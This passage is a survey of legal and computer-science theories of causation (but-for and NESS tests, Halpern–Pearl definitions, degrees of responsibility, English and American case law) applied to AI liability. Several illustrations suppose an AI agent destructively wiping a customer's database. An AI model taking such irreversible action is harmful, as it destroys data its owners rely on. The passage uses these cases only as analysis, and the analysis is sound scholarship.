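The test helps much less when nobody knows the causal law. Halpern's example is a patient who takes a new drug for a heart ailment and then dies. Whether the drug belongs to a sufficient set depends on what the drug does, which is the question being investigated. The same problem often arises with claims that some feature of a neural network produced a harmful output.

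Chance causes a different problem for the NESS test. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays. The bomb happens to explode after five minutes and destroys a house. Nothing made the explosion certain, or even likely, so there was no sufficient set, but whoever planted the bomb obviously destroyed the house. The but-for test gets this case right. But if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, both tests fail.

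Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a defect might lead to a harmful answer in only a few runs out of a hundred. This randomness is less of a problem than the bomb, because the computer's random draw is itself a fact about the run, and an investigator who has a record of it can include it in the set.

### Brakes that nobody pressed

In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Alabama, 1928), a company rented out a car after negligently failing to discover or repair its bad brakes. The driver negligently failed to brake and hit a pedestrian. Good brakes would not have prevented the injury, because the driver never pressed the pedal. If the brakes were bad enough, pressing the pedal would not have prevented it either, and neither omission was a but-for cause. The court held that the company was not liable because its failure had not caused the injury.

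Courts have decided many such cases in the same way. Wright cites a hotel with no fire escape, where the guest never looked for one, and a fireplace with inadequate instructions that the carpenter never read. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, mentions a steel erector who fell to his death. His employers had not given him a safety belt, but the House of Lords found that he would not have worn one.

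The NESS test doesn't obviously explain these decisions. A sufficient set can include the unpressed pedal without the state of the brakes, or the bad brakes without the pedal. In 1985 Wright argued that only the driver's omission was a cause, since bad brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them. He later admitted that this explanation was too brief, and that a reader could seemingly swap the two omissions and reach the opposite result.

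David Fischer, a law professor at the University of Missouri, gives an example in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (1992). A manufacturer leaves a necessary instruction off a label, the user never reads the label, and a bystander is hurt. Fischer describes each omission as sufficient for the injury and thinks courts cannot choose between them by analyzing the facts further. He argues that courts can settle such cases satisfactorily only by deciding as a matter of policy who should be liable.

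Wright answered in 2001 with an argument about the order in which a safeguard operates. Braking would have prevented the injury, so the question is why the car didn't brake. The condition of the brakes matters only once the driver presses the pedal. The driver never pressed it, so the driver's omission preempted the company's. Wright contrasts this with an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people each have to turn off a switch to prevent a fire and neither does. Neither switch depends on the other, so he counts both omissions as causes.

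This explains why the brakes and the switches seem different, but the argument also appears to identify causes where there are none. Suppose that nobody detects a tumour that is already untreatable. Whether treatment works matters only once someone has detected the tumour, so by Wright's reasoning the failure to detect it preempted the tumour's hopeless state and caused the death. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the jury in *Doull* evidently did not. Wright could reply that no causal law connects detecting such a tumour with surviving it, but the same is true of pressing the pedal and stopping a car whose brakes don't work.

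The court decisions also support Wright less than they seem to. A court that applied only the but-for test to the rental company would have cleared it without deciding whether the driver's omission was a cause. West describes the safety-belt case as a classic application of the but-for test. The decisions show that judges are reluctant to hold the supplier of an unused safeguard liable, but not that one omission can preempt another, a claim Moore denies. In *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, Wright (2024) criticises Moore for relying too much on his own intuitions, but Wright's argument about the brakes also starts from what people find natural to say.

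### A tool that misses and a person who never looks

Human oversight of AI often has the same structure as the brake case. A monitoring tool is supposed to raise an alert and a person is supposed to be watching for it, and the protection works only if both do their part. (If a reviewer waves through a harmful action that an AI agent proposed, the case is different. The agent's proposal and the reviewer's carelessness were both necessary, and the but-for test has no difficulty with either.)

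An unopened list is much like an unread label, because a flag on it can make a difference only if the radiologist looks. On Wright's reasoning, then, the failure to open the list caused the patient's death, and the tool's failure to flag the case did not. The tool's maker therefore escapes liability, however bad the threshold was, and the hospital can't defend itself by arguing that there was no flag to read.

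The answer may change with the design of the software. Suppose the tool sounds an alarm instead of adding scans to a list, and the radiologist habitually silences alarms without reading them. The radiologist can silence an alarm only after it sounds. It never sounded, so the habit never came into play, and the same reasoning seems to make the missed alarm the cause. But it would be strange if the maker's causal role depended on whether the tool used a list or an alarm, because in both designs the tool would have missed the tumour, the radiologist would have ignored a warning, and the patient would have lived only if someone had corrected both problems.

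If both omissions are causes, the maker and the hospital each contributed under either design, and neither can deny it by pointing to the other's failure. The drawback is that the maker may have to pay for a defect whose repair would not have saved this patient. Fischer would have the court make that choice openly. This seems better, because the facts are the same whichever label the court uses.

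The dispute may not need to be resolved, depending on why nobody looked. Wright accepts that a missing or defective safeguard is a but-for cause if people didn't try to use it because they knew it was missing or didn't work. A radiologist may have stopped opening the list because the tool had already missed so many tumours. If a properly calibrated tool would have kept her looking and flagged this scan, the bad threshold is a but-for cause of the death. Records of how often she opened the list in earlier months, and what she found there, would be good evidence of this.

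### Contributions too small to matter alone

In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the stench made a property downstream useless. Each discharge was trivial by itself, and it seems that stopping any one of them would not have helped. The court held that all the owners had caused the injury.

Suppose twenty-six mills made equal discharges and any fifteen would have been enough to cause the harm. Each mill's discharge, combined with fourteen others, forms a set that is sufficient only if that mill is included. Under the NESS test, all twenty-six discharges are therefore causes. Similarly, if a model learned a dangerous habit from ten thousand training documents and any eight thousand of them would have been enough, each of the ten thousand is a cause.

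Wright extends this to contributions of unequal size. Suppose one owner discharged fifteen units, which was enough alone, and another discharged eleven. The set for the smaller discharge contains those eleven units and the fact that the other owner released *at least* four, which is true because that owner released fifteen. By the same method, a person who throws a match into a raging forest fire counts as helping to destroy the forest, since the fire was at least big enough to destroy it with the match's help.

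Wright insists that this is not a verbal trick. Halpern thinks the answer should depend on what the larger polluter could have done. In his version, it takes fourteen units to cause the injury, and the owners discharge fifteen and thirteen. If the larger polluter had a valve and could have released only four units, the smaller discharge counts as a cause. If the larger polluter had only a switch that released fifteen units or none, the smaller discharge does not count. The answer depends on which possibilities the investigator allows, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

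### Stapleton's targeted but-for test

In 2001, the legal scholar Jane Stapleton proposed a test that looks easier to use. One imagines removing other factors, one at a time, until the harm would still happen with the factor under investigation but not without it. In her example, two hunters shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would be fatal. If one shot is removed, the victim still dies, but if the other is removed as well, the victim lives, so that other shot was a cause.

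In the tumour story, when the hospital relies on the list, correcting the radiologist's failure alone doesn't save the patient, but correcting the missed flag as well does. Under the test, the missed flag and the unopened list are therefore both causes. If the tumour was untreatable, no sequence of corrections saves the patient, so neither failure is a cause.

Wright's main objection is that the test can't detect preemption. If David's shot is removed, Pamela still dies of Claire's poison. If the poison is removed as well, she lives, so the test counts Claire as a cause of a death by shooting. Stapleton added a rule against removing a factor that completely preempted the one under investigation. Wright calls this circular, since one must already know which factor preempted the other. He also points out that the test doesn't count a small fire that joined a large one as a cause if the large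 fire was both necessary and sufficient.

Stapleton compares her method to a series of experiments that remove one factor at a time, but acknowledges that courts can't rerun cases involving human behaviour. Engineers can sometimes rerun software, so the test is attractive to them, as long as they also have a record of which process actually produced the harm.

### From cause to liability

Wright expects readers to lose interest in the technical version of his test and doesn't want juries to apply it. He suggests juries begin with the but-for test. If a factor fails that test, they should ask whether it was sufficient for the injury independently of the competing factors and was not preempted. If it fails again, they should ask whether it played any part, however small, in a complete account of how the injury happened.

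West found no sign that American courts were expressly using the NESS test. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly do once they learn of it. West recommends it to the Scottish courts, partly because a good test should lead different judges to the same result on the same facts. The NESS test is likely to do that for merged fires, but less likely to for double omissions, where Wright and Fischer agree on the facts but disagree about the cause.

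Like the but-for test, the NESS test counts too many omissions as causes. Fumerton and Kress observe that if a switchman fails to prevent two trains from colliding, the fact that Bill Gates was not supervising him also passes the test. They don't regard this as a serious fault, because the law has other ways to limit which causes matter.

Even a wrongful factual cause doesn't always lead to liability. According to Wright, courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that the injury would have happened anyway for an innocent reason, but not one who proves only that someone else's wrongdoing would have caused it. So even if the missed flag counts as a cause, the tool's maker might escape liability if a power cut had kept the radiologist from opening the list, but not if she had negligently ignored it.

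## Causal models that compute causes and degrees of responsibility

People can agree on the facts of a case and still get different answers from the NESS test, partly because they understand the word "sufficient" differently. Some computer scientists have tried to remove the ambiguity by writing equations for how an outcome depends on each factor, then defining "cause" so that they can calculate from the equations whether a factor is one. People can still disagree, but now they disagree about the equations. Halpern considers this an advantage, because informal and legal arguments about causes are often arguments about which description of the world is better.

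### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. In the tumour story, the variables are A (the missed flag), R (the radiologist's failure) and H (the patient's death), and each is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Background conditions outside the model determine A and R. The equation for H is H = A or R if the hospital relies on the list, H = A and R if the radiologist reads every scan, and H = 1 if the tumour was already untreatable.

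The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. H gets its value from A and R, but changing H does not change A or R. A model can therefore represent that a flagpole's height determines the length of its shadow and not the reverse.

An intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The notation [A ← 0] means correcting the tool and then recomputing the other variables. When the hospital relies on the list, R is still 1 after this intervention, so H is still 1 and the missed flag is not a but-for cause. If a flag would have set off an alarm that brought the radiologist to the screen, R would need an equation containing A, and correcting the tool would also change R.

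The equations in these models are usually deterministic, and the modeller puts any randomness into the background conditions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites recent work by the philosopher Sander Beckers that extends the approach to models with probabilistic equations.

Halpern argues that defining causes using a model that already contains causal relationships isn't circular, because the equations describe only what would happen under various interventions. People who agree on the equations may still need a definition of causation to determine which actual events caused the harm.

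### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The 2015 version sets three conditions for X = x to be an actual cause of an outcome φ in a model M with background conditions u. X can be one variable or several.

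1. X = x and φ both actually happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
2. There is a different setting x′ of X, and a set W of variables with actual values w, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w removes the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The second condition is the but-for test if W is empty and X is a single variable. It extends that test by letting us hold other variables fixed at their actual values.

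Suppose the hospital relies on the list and both failures occur. Setting A to 0 leaves H at 1 because R is still 1, and freezing R at its actual value makes no difference. The missed flag therefore fails the second condition, and the unopened list fails it for the same reason. Setting both A and R to 0 saves the patient, so the cause of death is the two failures together. Halpern calls each failure "part of a cause" and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts in this sense.

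If the radiologist reads every scan, setting either A or R to 0 saves the patient, so each failure is a cause on its own. If the tumour was untreatable, no setting of A and R saves the patient, so neither failure is a cause or part of one.

The earlier definitions counted each failure as a full cause when the hospital relied on the list. They let the investigator imagine, under complicated restrictions, that someone had opened the list, and then ask whether the missed flag made a difference. Halpern dropped this step after a series of counterexamples. In one, C shoots and kills a prisoner. A had loaded a gun for B, who never fired it. The 2001 definition counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of death, because one could imagine B firing and C not firing.

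Freezing is most useful for preemption. Let W be 1 if an AI agent wipes a database at noon and D be 1 if the disk fails at one o'clock. A third variable, K, is 1 if the disk failure is what destroys the data, which requires that the agent has not already done so:

K = D and not W

Data lost = W or K

In the actual case, W and D are both 1 and K is 0. If we hold K at 0 and set W to 0, the data survive, so the agent's action is a cause. No similar test makes the data loss depend on the disk failure, and the disk failure isn't part of a larger cause either. Without K, the model would treat the agent and the disk alike. Halpern compares K to the evidence a lawyer would offer about which of two gunmen killed someone, such as which side the bullet entered.

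### Degrees of responsibility

A bare list of causes treats a voter in an 11–0 election like a voter in a 6–5 election. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to distinguish them in 2004. One counts the smallest number of other changes, *k*, needed before the factor makes the difference between the outcome happening and not happening. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

1/(*k* + 1)

or 0 if the factor is not a cause at all. This formula originally accompanied the earlier definition, under which one may change other factors. With the 2015 definition, one can usually get the same number from the size of the smallest joint cause to which the factor belongs, so a member of a pair gets 1/2.

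| Case | Other changes needed (*k*) | Responsibility of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital relies on the list, both failures occur | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Radiologist reads every scan, both miss | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each winning voter, 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Each winning voter, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Twenty-six equal polluters, any fifteen enough | 11 | 1/12 | 13/6 |

A degree of responsibility measures how far a single factor was from being decisive. Two factors can both be decisive, so the degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1. In the Key Largo case, the jury's 67 and 33 per cent had to add up to 100, but if the crash needed both an inattentive driver and a car that failed to intervene, McGee and the car's failure would each have a degree of responsibility of 1. A degree of 1/2 for the missed flag does not mean that the toolmaker should pay half the damages, or that there is a 50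 per cent chance that the flag mattered.

The measure is also awkward to apply to AI defects because other people's carelessness reduces the maker's degree of responsibility. If a third safeguard in the same chain had failed too, the missed flag's responsibility would drop to 1/3, even though the tool had done nothing different. Carelessness by others also reduces the maker's responsibility under the but-for test, but more abruptly.

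Halpern himself calls the definition naive. If one voter controls a thousand votes and can split them, an ally with a single vote still gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change to how the thousand votes are cast can make the ally's vote decisive. He suggests alternatives that give some variables more weight, or count how many different changes would make a factor decisive.

Some evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's answer was from the right one. Later work by Gerstenberg,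 Lagnado and Ro'i Zultan suggests that people also consider how many ways a situation could arise in which someone's contribution would be decisive.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. Suppose a toolmaker thought it equally likely that a missed tumour would be untreatable, that the hospital would rely on an unopened list, or that a radiologist would read the scan and also miss it. The missed flag's responsibility in these cases would be 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively, so the maker's degree of blame is their average, 1/2. A court may care more about the probabilities the maker ought to have assigned after proper testing, and the same calculation works with those.

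### Two formal versions of the NESS test

In Halpern's 2008 formal version of the NESS test, a set of facts is sufficient if setting the variables to match those facts produces the outcome under all the background conditions in the model. The set is *strongly* sufficient if this remains true when one also fixes any other variables at their actual values. A fact is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual facts that would not be strongly sufficient without it.

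This handles the poisoned tea case. We add a variable for whether Pamela lives until the poison takes effect and then dies. Its actual value is 0 because David shot her first. When that variable is fixed at 0, there are some background conditions in which David doesn't shoot and Pamela survives the tea. Claire's poisoning is therefore not strongly sufficient for the death, so she is not a cause of it.

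Requiring the same outcome under *all* background conditions is demanding, though. Halpern gives the example of an election that officials would have called off in bad weather. The weather was fine, but no set of votes would have guaranteed a win in a storm, so no vote qualifies as a cause of the victory. He avoids this result by letting the investigator limit which background conditions count.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives a more damaging counterexample to Halpern's version of NESS. A trainee assassin is supposed to shoot someone, and his supervisor will shoot if he doesn't. The trainee loses his nerve, and the supervisor kills the victim. Her shot is a but-for cause of the death, but Halpern's version does not count it as a cause. The victim dies whatever the trainee does, so even an empty set of facts is "sufficient" for the death. An AI system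 has the same structure if a fallback model acts whenever the main model does not, and a test that for this reason did not count the fallback model's action as a cause of harm would be useless.

Beckers's version of NESS applies the test to one equation at a time and then joins the results into chains. It gives sensible answers in the assassins example, but the chains create a new problem. Suppose the AI agent had left the database alone and the disk had destroyed it at one o'clock. The agent's restraint was necessary for the disk to be what destroyed the data, and the disk caused the loss, so the chain would make the agent's restraint a cause of the loss.

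His counterfactual NESS definition prevents this by adding a condition. The factor must lead to the harm along some chain of variables, and at least one alternative to the factor must *not* lead to the harm along that chain or a shortened version of it. Wiping the database counts as a cause because it destroys the data directly, while leaving the database alone would lead to the loss only along a different chain, through the disk failure. The agent's restraint does not count, because its chain runs through the disk failure, and wiping the database would have led to the same loss along a shortened version of that chain that skips the disk.

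### Where the definitions disagree

The results in the table come from the simplest equations for each case. The database equations include the variable for whether the disk destroyed the data. The NESS column uses Beckers's version of Wright's test.

| Case | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl (2015) | Beckers's counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: two fires merge and burn down a house | Neither | Both | Only the pair | Both |
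| Preemption: an agent wipes a database before the disk fails | Neither | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Double omission: bad brakes and an unpressed pedal | Neither | Both | Only the pair | Both |

The rows for the fires and the brakes match because equations represent acts and omissions in the same way. Wright at least distinguishes the pedal from the brakes, so he would reject the NESS column's answer for the brakes.

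If one counts parts of causes as causes, as Halpern often does, the Halpern–Pearl answers in the table agree with both versions of NESS. This agreement is expected because *AUDITA* (2026) proves that being part of a Halpern–Pearl cause is equivalent to being a NESS cause in monotone models. These are roughly the models in which an extra failure never prevents the harm, and they include most simple arrangements of safeguards.

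The definitions give different results when the same event can both promote and prevent a harm. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) changes the prisoner example so that C shoots only if B does not. In an equivalent software case, an engineer gives an AI agent permission to delete a database, but the agent never issues the command. A clean-up script, which runs only if the agent has not issued the command, then deletes the database. Did the permission help to cause the loss?

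Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the permission is part of a cause. If the engineer had withheld permission *and* the agent had issued the command, the command would have failed, the script would not have run, and the data would have survived. Changing only the permission, or only the agent's behaviour, would not have saved the data. Beckers's definition doesn't count the permission, since nobody used it, and he seems right. A defender of Halpern and Pearl could reply that part of a cause is not itself a cause. But then neither of the two merging fires would be a cause, and avoiding that result was much of the reason for replacing the but-for test.

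The definitions also give different results when contributions are unequal in size. When a large polluter's discharge was enough by itself to cause the harm and a smaller one's was not, Wright's method counts both as causes. The 2015 definition counts only the larger polluter, since changing that polluter's action alone would have prevented the harm. Halpern isn't sure which answer is right, and notes that the aim in law is typically to treat the smaller polluter as a contributor.

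### Harm to someone who would have been as badly off anyway

A further question is whether a defect that helped to cause a bad outcome also left anyone worse off. In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed measuring the harm an action does by comparing it with a default action. In its simplest form, the harm is

max(0, value of the outcome under the default action − value of the actual outcome)

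If the default is a working tool, the missed flag does no harm when the list stays unopened or the tumour is untreatable, because the patient would have died anyway. Likewise, the agent that wiped the database did almost no harm, because its owner would have lost the data an hour later. A measure like this is useful for choosing between actions in advance, when what matters is how much better things could be, but it has the same weakness as the but-for test when used to attribute a past harm.

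Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a different definition of harm in the same year. They require that the action actually caused the outcome, in the Halpern–Pearl sense or a similar one, and that the outcome was worse than a default level of well-being. By this definition, the agent harmed the database's owner even though the disk was about to fail, provided that the default is for owners to keep their data.

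That default needs a justification, as the counterfactual baseline in a lawsuit does. Dying of a treatable tumour falls below the default if the default is the health a patient can expect from competent care, but not if it is the health of someone whose tumour nobody treats. An evaluator who reports that an AI system "harmed no one" should say which default they used.

### The modeller's choices

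Adding a variable to a causal model can change whether an event qualifies as a cause, even when the outcome stays the same. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started. Adding a variable to the unopened list example can have the same effect, which bears directly on Wright's argument about the order in which safeguards operate.

Suppose the hospital relies on the list, and the modeller adds a variable N for "the radiologist opens the list and finds no flag". The equations become

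N = A and not R

H = R or N

This predicts the same outcome as before in every case. But N is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0 and also set R to 0, the patient lives. The unopened list is now the sole cause and the missed flag isn't part of any cause, which is Wright's answer. A modeller working for the hospital could instead add a variable for "the tool raises a flag that nobody reads". By the same reasoning, the missed flag would then be the sole cause.

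Halpern defends this kind of result by arguing that adding a variable shows what the modeller cares about. That may be reasonable for an explanation, but it is worrying in a liability dispute, where each side could present an accurate model that blames the other. In the database case, the modeller has a good reason to include K, because logs can show that the agent acted first. Nothing in the hospital's records would favour either extra variable over the other. If the modeller includes both, each failure becomes a cause on its own, which seems fairer.

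Equations also leave out what is normal. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, although nobody has poisoned it. The drinker survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as H = A or R. A definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the two cases alike, even though the antidote seems to have had nothing to do with the survival and the missed flag plausibly had something to do with the death.

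Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock solve this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are and ignoring any that are less normal than what happened. This also helps keep too many omissions from counting as causes. If a hospital has a hundred doctors and none of them treats a patient, only the doctor assigned to the patient counts as a cause, because it would be abnormal for the others to step in.

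Norms can come from statistics, morality or law. Halpern suggests that a seat belt weaker than the legal standard could count as a cause of a death, while one that met the standard and broke in an extreme crash would not. The same reasoning could apply to an alert threshold, so the causal finding would depend partly on the standard a regulator chose. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could deny almost any cause by ranking the alternatives as abnormal. The ranking therefore needs its own evidence, and an investigator should publish the ranking with the equations.

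Researchers haven't settled on one definition of actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposed definitions and counterexamples, and notes that some philosophers now think there is more than one legitimate concept of actual cause. When a finding has serious consequences, it would be sensible to apply several definitions and report any differences in the results.

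### The cost of the calculation

Anyone can check the Halpern–Pearl definition by hand in a model with three variables, but with 50 other variables there are more than a quadrillion sets of variables that one might hold fixed. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking a joint cause is harder, because one must also show that no smaller part of it is already a cause. The 2015 definition is still easier to compute than the versions it replaced.

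The worst case may be rare. *AUDITA* shows that monotone models don't require a search for variables to hold fixed. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) translates a version of the NESS test into a program that a standard logic solver can run, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms. But these methods all start from a model that someone has already written, and for a neural network or a team of AI agents, finding the right equations is likely to be harder than solving them.

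## What courts do when the but-for test fails

Courts have decided overdetermined cases by making exceptions to the but-for test. Some exceptions cover harms where the facts are known and more than one factor was enough on its own to cause the harm, as with the merged fires. Others cover harms where nobody can find out which factor was responsible. Claims about AI can raise either problem, and an exception made for one usually does little to resolve the other.

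### Merged fires in American law

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway merged with others and burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The phrase became "substantial factor" in the first two Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of American law. Courts began using it in ordinary cases too, as the judge did in the Key Largo lawsuit. But jurors can't tell from the word "substantial" what to look for. Some may take it as stricter than the but-for test and others as a way round it. In *Doull*, the Massachusetts court dropped the phrase for most negligence cases and kept a special instruction for the rare ones with two sufficient causes.

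Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) replaced the phrase "substantial factor" with a narrower rule. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time had the others not occurred, each counts as a factual cause. The claimant still has to prove that the defendant's act would have been enough to cause the harm. The rule removes only the defence that something else would have caused the same harm. The official comments in effect adopt the NESS test by extending the rule to three people who carelessly lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, where any two of them would have been enough.

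If two companies' AI agents send commands at the same moment, and either command alone would erase a customer's only backup, both commands are causes under section 27. Moore found that courts are reluctant to treat either of two omissions as a cause, so the missed flag and the unopened list are harder cases.

American authorities disagree about whether a defendant is liable when the other cause was no one's fault. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for a fire that had merged with another of unknown origin, but indicated that the railway could have escaped liability by showing that the other fire was natural. The Restatement's comments apply section 27 even if lightning started the other fire. So if a faulty agent and a power surge erase a backup together, the agent's maker might be liable in one state but not in another.

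### A strict rule for criminal penalties

Federal law sets a minimum sentence of twenty years for selling certain drugs if death "results from" their use. Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs. Medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death, but they couldn't say that Banka would have lived without it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that this testimony was not enough to impose the twenty-year minimum.

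Justice Scalia reasoned from ordinary English. People would say that a 1–0 baseball win resulted from the team's one home run, but they wouldn't say that a 5–2 win resulted from a home run in the first inning. He also thought a "contributing" cause was too vague a standard for a criminal penalty, since no one could say how large the contribution had to be. The Court left open what should happen if the heroin would have killed Banka by itself.

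A statute that punished a developer when death "results from" a concealed defect would probably get the same reading. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the victim would have lived without the defect, and evidence that the defect made death more likely would not be enough. Legislators who want a broader rule can write "contributes to" instead.

### Shifting the burden of proof

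In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and shot hit him in the eye and lip. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. Neither hunter was more likely than not to have caused the eye injury, so the claim would normally have failed against both. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that his shot had not caused the injury.

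To use this rule, a claimant generally has to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and prove that each was careless. A patient might do this if a hospital used two triage tools, both with negligently high thresholds, and had lost the record of which one processed the scan. The rule would not help if an untreatable tumour might also explain the harm, because then it might not have been caused by anyone's carelessness.

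Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help with the unopened list either. It matters when the defendants lack evidence, but here the maker and the hospital can each meet the burden by proving that the other's failure was enough to cause the harm.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not identify which company had made it, so the court let them recover from each company in proportion to its share of the market. This worked because the companies had sold the same formula. Two AI tools with equal sales can miss very different numbers of tumours, so market share would be a poor measure of the harm each had done.

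### The English rule on increased risk

The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, after several employers wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not identify whose asbestos was responsible. The judges held that a worker need only prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

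The House of Lords meant the exception to the but-for test to be narrow. According to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, a claimant must show that proof is inherently impossible in the current state of science, that the defendant created a material risk of this kind of injury, and that the injury came from that risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords held each employer liable only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

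The English Court of Appeal applied the *Fairchild* exception to lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016). The six defendants were together responsible for 35.2 per cent of the worker's asbestos exposure, and they paid 35.2 per cent of the damages. In *Material Contribution, in fact*, slides for a talk to Scottish lawyers, Murray and Crawford describe the exception as confined to mesothelioma and closed to extension by analogy, which slightly overstates how narrow it is in England.

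Judges have recently been unwilling to go further. In *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026), families sued over fatal Covid infections in care homes. Because the virus was so widespread, they could not show which infections came from the alleged failures to follow official guidance. The High Court refused to apply *Fairchild*. Murray and Crawford draw a related point from *Edwards v 2 Sisters Food Group* (2025), another infection case, where the difficulty was a lack of evidence rather than scientific impossibility.

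Most uncertainty about AI differs from the uncertainty in asbestos cases. Nobody can go back and trace an asbestos fibre, but an engineer who still has the model and its inputs can run it again with a different threshold. If the developer has deleted them, courts have other ways of dealing with evidence that is missing because of something a person did. It often remains impossible to know whether a radiologist would have acted on a flag, but judges have long decided questions like that under the ordinary but-for test.

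### Material contribution to the harm

Under the material contribution approach, the claimant has to prove that the breach played a part in the harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. The dust came from hammers and grinders, and his employer was at fault only for the dust from the grinders. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinders' share was more than negligible. Murray and Crawford trace the idea to a Scottish case of 1866, in which six paper mills polluted a river and each owner blamed the other five.

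Many claims fail because the claimant can prove an increased risk of harm but not a contribution to it. In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), a worker had breathed in an industrial solvent and later developed Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal accepted that the solvent was a risk factor, but found no proof that it had contributed to his illness. The families in *Rehman* failed for the same reason. They argued that infection depends on dose, and that the "guilty" particles of virus had added to the dose. The judge replied that more virus in the building did not prove that any of the guilty particles had infected the person who died. According to CMS, the judge feared that a looser rule would extend *Fairchild* to ordinary disease cases without its controls.

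A patient who relied on this doctrine would therefore have to show that the tool's threshold caused it to miss this particular tumour, which the tool's score for the scan could settle. A study showing that the threshold increases the number of missed tumours would not be enough, because it would establish only that the threshold is a risk factor.

English lawyers disagree about whether material contribution is an exception to the but-for test. Murray and Crawford say that Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, who gave the main judgment in *Holmes*, took the view that a claimant must still prove that the disease would not have occurred but for the breach. According to the law reporters ICLR, the employer in that case complained that the trial judge had found a material contribution sufficient whether or not the disease would have happened anyway. The Law Society of Ireland's *Untangling the threads*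 quotes the Court of Appeal's description of this area as "bedevilled by apparent inconsistency and imprecision". LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports that the court has since reaffirmed the primacy of the but-for test, and warns that claimants increasingly substitute material contribution for it without checking that it suits their facts.

The doctrine does not help a claimant whose harm was complete before the breach. In the UK Supreme Court's *Davies (Respondent) v Bridgend County Borough Council (Appellant)* (2024), Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, had spread from a council's land into a neighbour's garden well before 2004. The council's breach began in 2013, when it should have known of the risk and begun treatment. The neighbour claimed £4,900 for the lasting fall in his property's value. He lost because the knotweed had already caused that fall before the breach,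 as the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024) explains. The same reasoning applies when an AI tool misses a tumour that was already untreatable.

### Twenty people and a bus

The UK Supreme Court departed from the but-for test much more openly in an insurance dispute, *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). Many businesses were insured against losses from infectious disease, and one policy in the case covered cases of disease within 25 miles of the business. When the government closed businesses across the country in March 2020, insurers argued that the local cases had made no difference, because the closures would have happened anyway. By that reasoning, no case of Covid anywhere had caused the lockdown.

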